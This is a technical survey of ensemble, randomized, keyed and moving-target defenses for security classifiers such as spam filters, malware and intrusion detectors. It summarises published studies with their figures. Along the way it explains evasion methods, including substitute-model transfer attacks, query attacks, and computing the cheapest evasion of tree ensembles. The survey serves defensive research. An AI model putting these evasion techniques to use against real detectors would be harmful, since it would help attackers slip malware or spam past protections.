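# Ensembles, randomization and moving-target defenses for security classifiers

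## Security classifiers, evasion and the case for a changing target

A security classifier, or detector, is a trained model that labels a file, an email or a stream of network traffic as malicious or benign. Spam filters, antivirus products and intrusion detection systems rely on such models. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious sample so that the detector labels it benign but it still does what the attacker intended. If the detector is a single model that stays the same for months, attackers have plenty of time to find such a change, and one that works once will keep working.

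Some defenses are designed to deny the attacker a fixed model. A defender can combine several detectors into an ensemble, train them on random subsets of the features, pick a detector at random for each input, keep part of the detector secret, or replace the models periodically. These methods work differently, but all rest on the claim that variety and change make evasion take more effort.

### From a file to a score

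A detector converts an object z into a list of numbers φ(z), called features. It then uses a scoring function s to compute a score from the features, and labels z malicious when s(φ(z)) ≥ t, where t is a threshold.

The simplest example comes from email, where the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin adds up the scores of the rules each message matches. By default, it marks a message as spam if the total is 5.0 or more, though the project's wiki page *Adjusting Rule Scores* recommends a threshold of 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. The page describes an old spam message that got past a threshold of 9.0 with a total of about 1.3. Three exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65, the lack of a plain-text version added 0.32, and a few smaller matches added the rest. According to SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, a genetic algorithm set the rule scores in version 2 and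 a simple neural network set them in version 3, in both cases to catch spam with few false alarms.

Programs need many more features. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) turn a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These cover its size, how random its bytes look, matches for 76 strings or patterns, header fields, details of its digital signature, and 88 kinds of parsing error or warning. A model built from decision trees and trained on 2.6 million files then produces the score. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) describes each network flow (the packets of one connection) with 82 numbers, such as packet counts, sizes and timings.

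The threshold sets the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Zaro sets it at the 99th percentile of benign flow scores, so the false positive rate, the share of benign traffic that raises an alarm, is about 1%. At the same rate, the *EMBER2024* model catches 94.48% of malware, but Joyce and colleagues point out that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Any detector can catch more attacks if its owner tolerates more false alarms, so detection and evasion rates mean little without the corresponding false positive rate.

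Averages over ordinary malware can also overstate how well a detector works. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first. On these files, the area under their model's precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of the drop is due to malware being far rarer in this test, but Joyce and colleagues conclude that their models struggle with such files much as the antivirus products did.

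### Why a fixed model can be studied

A fixed detector gives the same answer to the same input, so whatever an attacker learns about it stays true. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* showed how an attacker can exploit this in linear detectors, which add up weighted features as SpamAssassin does. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, changes features step by step, and infers the weights from where the label flips. If features can take any value and the attacker's cost grows in proportion to each change, the attacker only needs to change the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest-cost evasion with only polynomially many queries.

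Deployed products have had this problem too. A 2020 public vulnerability notice warned that the email security company Proofpoint put scores in email headers, and that anyone who collected enough of them could train a copycat model and use it to craft emails that score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) adds that customers commonly run the spam engine in question alongside a second scoring service. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, together with a universal bypass of Cylance's malware model. Researchers demonstrated both, and neither led to attacks in the wild, according to NIST. Its example from real attackers comes from 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Analysts found 100 evasive pages among them, whose makers had used simple methods, mostly cropping, masking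 or blurring images.

Studying a classifier does not guarantee that an attacker can evade it, however. Zaro attacked four flow detectors with changes that at most roughly doubled a typical feature, and the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. The same detectors did far worse on attack families missing from their training data, catching 76.2% on average at best and 22.8% at worst. Resisting evasion and recognizing new attacks are therefore separate abilities, and the defenses discussed here aim to improve the first.

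### What the attacker knows

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, divide an attacker's possible knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the detector's feedback. Three common labels summarize how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who can at most submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the features and have data similar to the training data but lack the model.

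An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. NIST asks for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks because defenses have repeatedly looked good against weak attackers and then failed against better ones.

Researchers use the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" loosely, so two "black-box" results may rest on rather different assumptions about the attacker. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, give their gray-box attacker the detector's actual training data. Their black-box attacker sees only the detector's output labels but still has a rough idea of what kind of features it extracts. Other studies let a black-box attacker read the detector's score, which is much more informative because it shows whether a change helped even when the label does not change.

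### The changed sample must still work

Malware must still run after an attacker alters it, while an altered image only has to look right. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain that this makes evasion harder because an attacker may be able to calculate a feature vector that the detector would pass but have no way to build a working program with those features. Under their four conditions, the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the program must keep its behavior, it must look plausible to a human who inspects it, and the change must survive cleaning steps such as the removal of unused code.

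Their own attack on Android detectors meets these conditions by copying code from benign apps into the malware, behind a test that is never true, so it never runs. Each copied fragment also adds features the attacker did not seek, and the search has to account for them. The limits are different in network traffic. Zaro lets the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, because attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine replies.

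Rashid and Such define the attacker's goal using a detector O, which outputs 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and a function check, which tests what a program does. The attacker wants to change a sample X into X′ such that O(X) = 1, O(X′) = 0 and check(X) = check(X′). Rashid and Such apply the last condition through lists of permitted feature changes and do not build the changed programs, so their experiments give only a lower bound on preserved function.

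### Transfer attacks and query attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the detector, builds a sample that evades the substitute, and then submits it to the detector. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between malicious and benign samples. In Rashid and Such's black-box version, the attacker sends the detector up to about 1,500 samples, records the labels and trains four substitutes of different types on them. With full access to these substitutes, the attacker alters a malware sample until one of them labels it benign, undoes any change that would break the program, and tests the result on the others. The attacker submits the sample to the detector only if it evades at least three of the four substitutes.

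In a query attack, the attacker tests malware directly against the detector, without a substitute model. The attacker adds features from benign programs to the malware, resubmits it after each change, and stops when the detector labels it benign or the queries run out.

An attack can combine a substitute model with queries to the target. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on a substitute, where it learns which change to make next and when a query is worthwhile. The agent succeeded in 78.8% of cases on average against seven Android detectors that returned only labels. Reusing its learned policy on a new detector gave an 82% relative gain in success over reusing finished samples, so what an attacker learns can remain useful after a particular evasive file stops working.

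### Measures of evasion cost

Researchers count the cost of evasion in several ways:

- Changes to the sample. For images, the size of the change matters because people might notice it. Few users would notice extra bytes in a program, so *MAB-Malware* (2020) counts the editing actions instead. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) caps the growth of the file at 5% in one of its attacks.
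- Queries. NIST puts the typical number for recent black-box attacks below 1,000. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), an attack on a simple email classifier averaged about 78 queries per email. It altered 22% of the words, or nine to ten words in an email of average length, and succeeded on 97% of the emails that the classifier had got right.
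- Computing and time. Pierazzi and colleagues needed a few minutes per evasive app.
- Labor. Biggio and colleagues speak of the time, skills and resources that an attacker must spend to find and exploit a weakness. This may be what matters most to a real criminal, and it is the hardest to put a number on.
- Failed attempts. The evasion rate is the share of evasive samples that get through. Rashid and Such add a repeat evasion rate, which is how often one sample gets through in 100 submissions. On a fixed detector the answer is always 0 or 100.

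These demands on an attacker are hard to compare. A gray-box attacker who has the training data can build substitute models without querying the classifier, but must first get the data. A defense that doubles the number of queries an attack needs may therefore hinder one attacker a lot and another not at all. Querying also risks detection, since a burst of near-identical files can reveal the attacker.

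### Four defenses that are easy to confuse

The terms "ensemble", "randomized" and "moving target" often appear together in this literature, sometimes for the same system. A simple way to tell them apart is to submit the same input twice and, if the answers differ, find out what changed in between.

| Defense | Does the same input get the same answer? | What changed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
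| Fixed ensemble: several members and one fixed rule for combining their outputs | Yes | Nothing changes short of an ordinary update |
| Randomized detector: fresh randomness for every decision | Not always, even a second later | Only the random draw |
| Keyed detector: a secret value shapes the decision | Yes, as long as the secret stays the same | The secret value |
| Moving-target defense: the models, or the way of choosing among them, change over time | Yes for a while in some designs, then perhaps not | The models or the way of choosing |

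Most of the confusion comes from the timing of the randomness. A defender who trains each member on a random subset of the features uses randomness only during training, and the resulting ensemble is fixed. If the defender keeps the choice of features secret, as the network detector Anagram does with its mask, the result is a keyed detector. Its output is as consistent as any fixed model's, but an attacker who knows the algorithm cannot reproduce it exactly without the secret. Changing the secret on a schedule also makes it a moving-target defense.

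Usage varies here too. Rashid and Such sort defenses into static, hybrid and dynamic by how stable their answers are. They count a random choice among unchanging models as a dynamic moving-target defense, whereas it is listed in the table as a randomized detector.

The test needs more than one input, since two quite different models will agree on most files. Rashid and Such repeat it 100 times on each of a range of inputs. An attacker can do the same to find out what sort of defense is in place.

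### The argument in five premises

Biggio and colleagues describe the usual contest between attackers and defenders as a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the detector and finds a way past it, the defender collects the new samples and retrains, and the attacker starts again. Defenses built on variety and change are meant to make each round take the attacker more time and resources. The case for these defenses rests on five premises.

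1. The attacker needs a working picture of the detector. It may be a copy of the model, a substitute, or just a record of answers to past queries, but without one the attacker is guessing. Keyed detectors lean on this premise most directly, since the secret is there to spoil the picture.

2. A sample built against one member fails against others. The members have to go wrong on different inputs, above all on inputs that someone has built to evade one of them. The name for this property is diversity. Without it, neither voting among the members nor choosing between them at random gains much.

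3. The attacker cannot learn the set of members, or the way the defender chooses among them, at an affordable price. The price may be queries, computing, labor or the risk of discovery. For a keyed detector, the equivalent is the price of recovering the secret.

4. The detector changes before the attacker can use that knowledge. This one belongs to moving-target defenses. It compares two speeds, how fast the attacker learns and how fast the defender replaces what there was to learn, and it also requires that the old knowledge be of little use against the new models.

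5. The defender can bear the cost. Several models take more computing than one, and new models need training and testing before they go into service. False alarms count as well, because a rule that blocks whatever any single member dislikes also collects every member's mistakes.

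## Combining several detectors by voting, averaging or veto

The most direct way to add variety is to run several detectors on each input and combine their outputs by a fixed rule. The rule affects the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary inputs and determines how many detectors an attacker has to fool.

### Combination rules

Voting rules use only the members' labels. An ensemble of n members labels an input malicious if at least k of them do, and the common rules differ in the value of k:

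- In a majority vote, k is the smallest whole number above n/2, such as two out of three.
- In a veto vote, k = 1, so any single member can block an input.
- Under unanimity, k = n, so every member has to agree before the ensemble blocks anything.

Other rules use the members' scores. Score averaging compares the mean of the scores, or a weighted sum, with a threshold. Stacking trains another model, the combiner, which takes the members' outputs as features and learns how to weigh them.

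Security products combined detectors in these ways well before researchers analyzed how well such combinations resist evasion. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) point out in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* that the open-source intrusion detection system Snort applies a veto, since one matching test is enough to raise an alarm. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of its rules, so it belongs with the averaging systems.

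When scores are averaged, an attacker can sometimes evade detection by sharply lowering one member's score, even if a majority vote would still block the file. Suppose three members score a malicious file 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. If the attacker lowers only the first score, to 0.1, the average falls from 0.73 to 0.47 and the file passes. A majority vote would still block it, two to one. Lecture slides from Stanford University also list a product rule, for members that estimate how probable an input is under normal traffic. One estimate near zero pulls the whole product down, so the rule works much like a veto.

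### The arithmetic, with and without independence

If three detectors each catch 90% of malware, wrongly flag 1% of benign files and make independent mistakes, a majority vote flags a file when exactly two or all three of them flag it. It therefore catches 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% of malware and wrongly flags 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, of benign files. Under the same assumptions, a veto rule, which lets any one detector block a file, catches 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of malware but wrongly flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of benign files. Requiring all three to agree catches only 0.9³ = 72.9% of malware but wrongly flags 0.01³, or one in a million, benign files.

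The ranges in the table show what can happen if the members keep their individual rates but their mistakes overlap in some other way.

| Rule | Detection if independent | False positives if independent | Possible detection | Possible false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.2% | 0.03% | 85–100% | 0–1.5% |
| Veto | 99.9% | 2.97% | 90–100% | 1–3% |
| Unanimity | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 70–90% | 0–1% |

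A majority vote misses less malware and raises fewer false alarms than its members when their mistakes are independent, but it can do worse than any of them if the mistakes overlap. For example, if each pair among three detectors misses a different 5% of malware, each detector misses 10%, but the majority vote misses 15%.

The table also shows why comparing a veto with a single detector on detection alone is misleading. To bring the veto's false positive rate back to 1%, the defender would have to run each member at a rate of about 0.33%, and each member catches less at that stricter setting.

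### What ten antivirus engines missed

Real detectors do not make independent mistakes. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) built *CloudAV*, a service that sends new files from users' computers to a central server, where ten antivirus engines and two behavioral analysis tools examine them. They tested the antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. On samples less than a week old, a single engine caught 59.6% on average. When a flag from any engine counted as a detection, two engines caught 77.6%, three caught 84.8% and all ten caught 94.4%.

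That is a large improvement, but far smaller than it would be if the engines' misses were independent. Multiplying the ten engines' miss rates gives about one sample in 18,000 that should get past all of them, but about one in 18 did. Some new malware is hard for all the engines to detect, and adding an eleventh of the same kind would probably not help much with it.

The choice of engines mattered as well as the number. The best group of three caught 93.6% of the week-old samples. The worst caught 69.1%, less than the best single engine (78.6%).

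Oberheide and colleagues also tried stricter voting rules. They gathered 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password recovery tools, that at least one engine had flagged. Requiring two engines to agree left 5 of these false alarms, three left 2, and four left none. Requiring four engines instead of one reduced detection over the whole year's malware only from 97.7% to 93.9%. A dozen known false alarms are not enough to estimate a false positive rate, but the results suggest that engines agree more often when they flag malware than when they flag harmless files.

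The study used malware found in circulation, none of it built to get past this particular set of engines. Its results support ensembles as a way to catch more ordinary malware, but they don't show whether ensembles resist deliberate evasion.

### What it costs to fool several members

An attacker looks for changes that make several members fail at once. Suppose that members A, B and C all detect a piece of malware, and that evading them individually takes 4, 5 and 6 feature changes. The number of changes needed to evade the ensemble depends on how much these three sets overlap. They might be disjoint, so that no change helps against more than one member, or nested, so that B's five changes include A's four and C's six include B's five.

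| Rule | Members to fool | Cost if disjoint | Cost if nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one | 4 | 4 |
| Majority | Any two | 9 | 5 |
| Veto | All three | 15 | 6 |

In the nested case, a defender who replaces C with a majority vote of all three makes evasion easier, because the attacker now needs fewer than the 6 changes required to evade C alone. A veto is always at least as hard to evade as its strongest member, because the attacker must fool every member. But in the nested case it is no harder to evade than C, and it adds the false alarms of A and B.

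Matching false positive rates shrinks the veto's advantage further. If each member has to become more lenient to keep total false alarms down, the effort needed to evade each one (4, 5 and 6) will tend to fall too.

The table assumes that changes do not interfere with each other. In practice, a change that lowers A's score might raise B's, and the attacker could then need more than 15 changes or find no set of changes that works. This is the best outcome for the defender and the reason to combine detectors that use different features.

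### Adding and splitting features in a spam filter

The 2009 chapter by Biggio and colleagues was an early attempt to study ensembles with a model and measurements rather than intuition. It examines two ways of building an ensemble.

Defenders can make evasion more expensive by continuing to add members to the ensemble, as maintainers of spam filters do when spammers find a new trick. Suppose a filter adds up its members' scores and blocks a message when the total S reaches a threshold t. If lowering any score by one point costs the spammer one unit, the cheapest evasion costs S − t, and it is worthwhile only if a delivered message earns more than that. A new member that adds points to the message raises the cost by the same amount. With t = 5 and S = 7, for example, evasion costs 2. If new members add 1.5 points, it costs 3.5, and a spammer who earns 3 per message no longer profits from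 it. This defense works only if the threshold stays the same and the new members add little to the scores of legitimate mail.

Biggio and colleagues tested this with SpamAssassin and a public collection of 75,419 emails. They added the filter's 619 tests in six batches and ran each version on 65,419 of the emails. For each version, they calculated how well a spammer would do with changes optimized against the previous version and with changes optimized against the new one. Once the filter had more than 319 tests, spammers with outdated changes did worse than if they had changed nothing, because they had spent effort on the changes and the new tests still caught most of their messages. Spammers who optimized again did better, though their gain tended to shrink as the number of tests grew.

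The other design splits a fixed set of features among several members and combines the members' decisions by veto. Each feature is 1 if the message has some suspicious characteristic and 0 otherwise. To evade a single linear detector, the attacker removes the characteristics with the largest weights until the total drops below the threshold. With the ensemble, the attacker has to do this for every member that flags the message.

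The veto is essential to this design. If the members are linear and the defender averages their scores instead, the result is another linear detector, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear detectors would apply to it unchanged.

Biggio and colleagues compared a single linear support vector machine (SVM) with ensembles of 3 and 11 members. One member of each ensemble was SpamAssassin's own text classifier, and the others were linear SVMs that each received a random share of the remaining tests. When the attacker could switch off one feature, the single SVM missed about 70% of spam, while the ensembles missed 35% to 45%.

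Evading the ensembles took up to twice as many changes as evading the single SVM, but before any attack the ensembles missed more spam and raised more false alarms. On an error measure that weighted the false positive rate 100 times as heavily as the miss rate, the single SVM was two to three times better. The comparison was not made at equal false positive rates, so the single SVM might have gained some of the same advantage if its owner had accepted as many false alarms.

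Both experiments also work with test results rather than altered emails. They assume that a spammer can switch off any test. In one experiment, the effort this takes equals the test's score, and in the other it is the same for every test. A real spammer would find some tests trivial to avoid and others nearly impossible.

### Ensembles for network payloads

Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006), in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection Systems*, could test their defense against a real evasion attack. They started from PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value appears in the data part of normal packets and flags packets that deviate. A stronger version counts pairs of adjacent bytes. A team that included Perdisci and Lee had already shown how to evade both with a "polymorphic blending attack", which re-encodes the malicious data so that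 its byte statistics resemble those of normal traffic.

The ensemble has 11 members, each of which counts pairs of bytes a different distance apart. The first counts adjacent bytes, the second counts bytes with one position between them, and so on up to a gap of ten. A clustering step merges the 65,536 possible pairs into as few as 10 groups. Each member is a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal traffic without needing examples of attacks. The members decide by majority vote whether traffic is normal.

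Perdisci and colleagues trained the system on one day of requests to a university web server and measured false positives on the next four days, about 1.3 million packets. They then ran 18 attacks, counting each as detected if at least one of its packets raised an alarm. With 40 groups per member, the ensemble detected all 18 at a false positive rate of 0.49%. The original PAYL caught the blending attack only once its false positive rate reached 4.02%, and the adjacent-pairs version still missed it at 11.25%.

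This is good evidence that a sample built against one model can fail against models that measure something else. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who targets the ensemble, because the blending attack was designed to evade the adjacent-pairs version of PAYL. Perdisci and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to imitate the statistics of seven-byte sequences to evade the ensemble, which should be much harder, but they did not try to build such an attack.

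Two other results from the same experiments complicate the case for voting. When the members used PAYL's simpler distance measure instead of SVMs, the ensemble did no better than its best member, probably because the members made the same mistakes despite their different features. One of those simpler detectors, used alone with adjacent pairs merged into 10 groups, caught all 18 attacks at a false positive rate of around 0.1%. Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because they expected an attacker to adapt to the single detector easily. They may well have been right, but they did not test this.

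### Stacking to close off empty regions

*One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) combines detectors chosen for their complementary weaknesses. An ordinary two-class detector learns to separate known malicious and benign samples. Its training doesn't constrain how it labels regions without data, so it may label large empty regions benign, and an attacker can move a sample into one of them. A one-class detector trained on benign samples rejects anything unfamiliar, but it is less accurate on ordinary inputs because it isn't trained on malware.

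The system uses a two-class SVM, a one-class SVM trained on benign samples and a one-class SVM trained on malicious samples. Another one-class SVM, trained only on benign samples, combines their scores. An input passes if its three scores together resemble those of a typical benign input.

In contrast to the payload study, this one attacked the finished ensemble. The attacker lowers the combined score step by step, following its gradient, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest. If G is the combiner and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the members' scores, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole system:

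∇g(x) = (∂G/∂g₁)∇g₁(x) + (∂G/∂g₂)∇g₂(x) + (∂G/∂g₃)∇g₃(x)

One version of the attacker knew everything about the system. Another knew the features and the type of model but had to train a substitute on a smaller set of samples labeled by the target.

The tests used 5,000 emails described by 500 words, and 2,000 PDF files described by counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add or remove words in spam but could only add keywords to PDFs, because removing objects tends to break the file. Biggio and colleagues measured average detection at false positive rates below 1%. Without an attack, the ensemble was about as good as the two-class SVM on spam and slightly worse on PDFs. As the attacker made more changes, the two-class SVM's detection dropped sharply against both kinds of attacker, while the ensemble's declined more slowly.

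This is stronger support for ensembles than the earlier studies provide, because the attacker knew about the defense and the false positive rates were comparable. But gradient descent can get stuck and miss an easier evasion, so the measured effort is an upper limit on what the best attacker would need.

### A fixed ensemble is still one function

A fixed ensemble computes a single function F(x) = R(s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)), where R is the combination rule. An attacker can query F, or train a substitute on its labels, without knowing that it is an ensemble. The ensemble may be a more complicated target than a single model, but it is just as fixed. A detector that picks a member at random each time can give different outputs for the same input. Existing attacks were poorly suited to such mixtures, so *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) introduces a new one.

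For some ensembles, there are proofs that an attacker can study F with a feasible number of queries. In a veto vote of linear members, each member draws a flat boundary, and an input passes only if it is on the benign side of all of them. The benign region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two benign points stays inside it. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended Lowd and Meek's result from linear detectors to detectors whose benign or malicious region is convex. An attacker can get close to the optimal evasion with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) includes regions bounded by many flat surfaces, which is what the veto produces. The longer paper also assumes that the detector does not adapt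 during the attack, which matters for moving-target defenses.

Stevens and Lowd (2013) proved in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* that finding an optimal evasion of such a combination is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case efficiently. This result concerns the worst case, so the ensembles people actually train may still be easy to evade. Stevens and Lowd also found that unions and intersections of linear detectors can be vulnerable to attacks like Lowd and Meek's.

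### Computing the cheapest evasion of a tree ensemble

Much of the early work on ensembles and evasion used linear members, a limitation that Zhang, Huang and Chan (2014) pointed out in *Hardness of evasion of multiple classifier system with non-linear classifiers*. Decision trees are an important non-linear case, because detectors such as the *EMBER2024* malware model combine many of them. Each tree applies a series of tests to individual features, such as whether feature 7 is below 0.5, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees and compares the sum with a threshold.

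Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even finding some input that such an ensemble puts in a chosen class is NP-complete. They then showed how to find the cheapest evasion anyway for models that standard training methods produce. Their method turns the problem into a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimization problem for which good commercial software exists:

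1. Each distinct question in the trees becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. Constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a value below 0.3 also counts as below 0.5.
2. Each leaf gets a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and it has to match the answers on the path that leads to it.
3. The numbers at the active leaves must add up to a total on the other side of the threshold.
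4. Among all the solutions, the software looks for the one closest to the original input. The trees only compare features with thresholds, so the distance can be computed from the 0-or-1 answers.

Solving this program finds the smallest permitted change that evades detection, whereas a gradient attack may fail only because it is weak. The program can also include rules about valid inputs, for example that exactly one of several features must be present.

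Kantchelian and colleagues tested how easily models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s could be fooled, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. Two of the models were an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and a random forest of 80 trees. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, but they were the easiest to fool, whether the change to an image was measured by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance or the largest change to any pixel. Two simple linear models with six times the error rate were harder to fool, as was an ensemble that took the maximum over 30 linear classifiers for each digit. The researchers could also compute optimal evasions for that ensemble, despite the NP-hardness result.

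The experiment used images, not malware, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Boosted trees are also a special kind of ensemble, because each tree makes a small correction and would be a poor detector alone. The experiment therefore does not show that ten separately developed antivirus engines would be equally fragile, but it does show that neither having many members nor high accuracy is enough to make evasion difficult.

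To make the boosted trees more resistant, the same study added altered images to their training data. In each round of training, Kantchelian and colleagues changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to fool the current model, and added the results with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds and more than 11 million altered images, the model was slightly more accurate than before, and fooling it required changing more pixels than for any other model tested. The optimization software had not finished searching for an optimal evasion after a day. On the other three measures of distance, however, the model was easier to fool than the original trees.

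How much that matters depends on the features. When every feature is either present or absent, as with the words in a simple spam filter, the total change is the number of features changed, and a defender needs protection against a few large changes. If the features are continuous, such as packet timings, an attacker may be able to make many small changes instead.

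## Training members on random subsets of features or data

A defender with one training set and one learning algorithm can build an ensemble by training each member on a different random part of the data. Bagging gives each member a random set of samples, while the random subspace method, also called feature bagging, gives each a random set of features. Researchers developed both methods to make classifiers more accurate, but the methods may also make evasion harder, because averaging such members tends to spread a detector's reliance over more features.

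### The two algorithms

Both methods start with N labeled samples, n features and a learning algorithm. To build an ensemble of M members by bagging, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw N samples at random from the training set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some samples will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Train a member on this draw, using all n features.
3. Repeat until there are M members.

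In the random subspace method, every member sees all the samples but only some of their features:

1. Pick F of the n features at random.
2. Delete the other features from all N samples and train a member on what is left.
3. Repeat with a new random pick until there are M members.

The defender combines the trained members by averaging their scores or by voting. Random forests do this with decision trees, using random subsets of both the features and the data. The ensemble stays fixed after training, unlike a detector that removes a new random set of features for every decision.

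### How averaging spreads the weight

Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 in every malicious training file and 0 in every benign one. A learner could classify the training files perfectly by putting all its weight on x₁, so that the score equals x₁. If the threshold is 0.4, an attacker can evade detection by removing x₁ alone, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Training one member on each feature alone gives scores of x₁ and x₂, which average to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Removing one feature leaves an average of 0.5, which is still above the threshold, so the attacker has to remove both.

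The gain depends on the threshold. At 0.6, removing either feature would be enough to evade the detector. A lower threshold gives more protection, but the detector will also flag any benign file that has one of the two features.

The example also makes the method look better than it would in practice. A standard SVM would already split the weight between two identical features, because its training penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². Random feature subsets should matter more when one feature is clearly stronger than the rest and a learner trained on all the features relies heavily on it. Members trained without that feature have to rely on weaker ones. Bagging works less directly, by leaving some samples out of each member's training set, which may lower the average weight of the features that look best on the full set.

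Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving any single feature too much weight, and proposed a training method to prevent it. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) suggests several ways to even out the weights of a linear detector, which may reduce its accuracy. One way is to average linear classifiers trained on random subsets of the features, which is nearly the same as the random subspace method.

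That similarity led to two studies of spam filters. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, asked whether bagging and the random subspace method produce more even weights and so resist evasion better. They extended the experiments in a journal article the same year, *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*.

The argument for spreading weight evenly across features differs from older arguments for ensembles. One was that an attacker has to evade several detectors instead of one. Biggio and colleagues considered this poorly supported, pointing out that an impostor can fool some biometric systems that check several traits, such as face and fingerprint, by faking only one. Another was that an ensemble can keep the attacker from learning enough about the detector, an idea the same researchers had explored in *Adversarial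 Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008). Spreading weight evenly doesn't require secrecy, because an attacker who knows every weight still has to change more features if no feature counts for much.

### Measuring evenness

Biggio and colleagues used a measure based on how much of the total weight belongs to the largest weights. Sort the weights by absolute value, and let F(k) be the share of the total that the k largest make up. Evenness is then

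E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 if a single feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equally large. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0) give F(1) = F(2) = 1 and E = 0, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give F(1) = 0.5, F(2) = 1 and E = 1.

The researchers used the public email collection on which they had tested SpamAssassin a year earlier. They trained text classifiers on the first 20,000 emails and tested them on the next 20,000. The classifiers used 20,000 features, each recording whether a particular word was present. The base classifiers were a linear SVM and logistic regression, which also learns a weighted sum. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. For the random subspace method, each member used 30%, 50% or 80% of the features. For bagging, each member's sample was 30%, 50% or 100% of the size of the training set.

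The simulated attacker could change a limited number of words in each spam message. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, removing those that count toward spam and adding those that count against it, until the limit is reached. This is the best possible attack on a linear detector with yes-or-no features. Two weaker versions shuffle this order, one partly and the other completely. All three attacks change the feature lists directly, without producing emails.

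### Results for text classifiers

The measure of success was the area under the detection curve for false positive rates up to 10%, which is equivalent to the average detection rate over that range. Before any attack, the single logistic regression averaged 99.4% and the ensembles of logistic regressions averaged 99.6% or 99.7%, so the defense did not reduce accuracy.

The weights became only slightly more even. Evenness rose from 0.309 for the single logistic regression to at most 0.346 with bagging and 0.342 with random subspaces. For the SVM, it rose from 0.233 to at most 0.274 with bagging and 0.251 with random subspaces. Small ensembles with small subsets had less even weights than a single classifier, probably because some words are never used. With five members each trained on 30% of the words, about 17% of the words (0.7⁵) are in none of the subsets and get no weight.

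Bagging always helped against the attacker with full knowledge. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly against this attacker when there were at least 10 members, but they never helped the SVM, even where they had made its weights a little more uniform.

The attacker's knowledge affected detection much more than the defender's training method did. An attacker with full knowledge could lower average detection to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words, whether the detector was a single logistic regression or an ensemble of them. An attacker whose ranking of the words was partly wrong had to change more than 60, and one who changed words in random order had to change more than 400. This supports the premise that attackers need reasonably accurate knowledge of the detector, but bagging and random subspaces do not keep that knowledge from them.

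### Results for SpamAssassin

The second set of experiments replaced SpamAssassin's rule scores with weights from the same learning methods. There were 549 features, one for each test that matched at least one email. Nine of these tests indicate the output of SpamAssassin's own text classifier and are far more informative than the rest, so a learner trained on all the features gives most of the weight to these nine.

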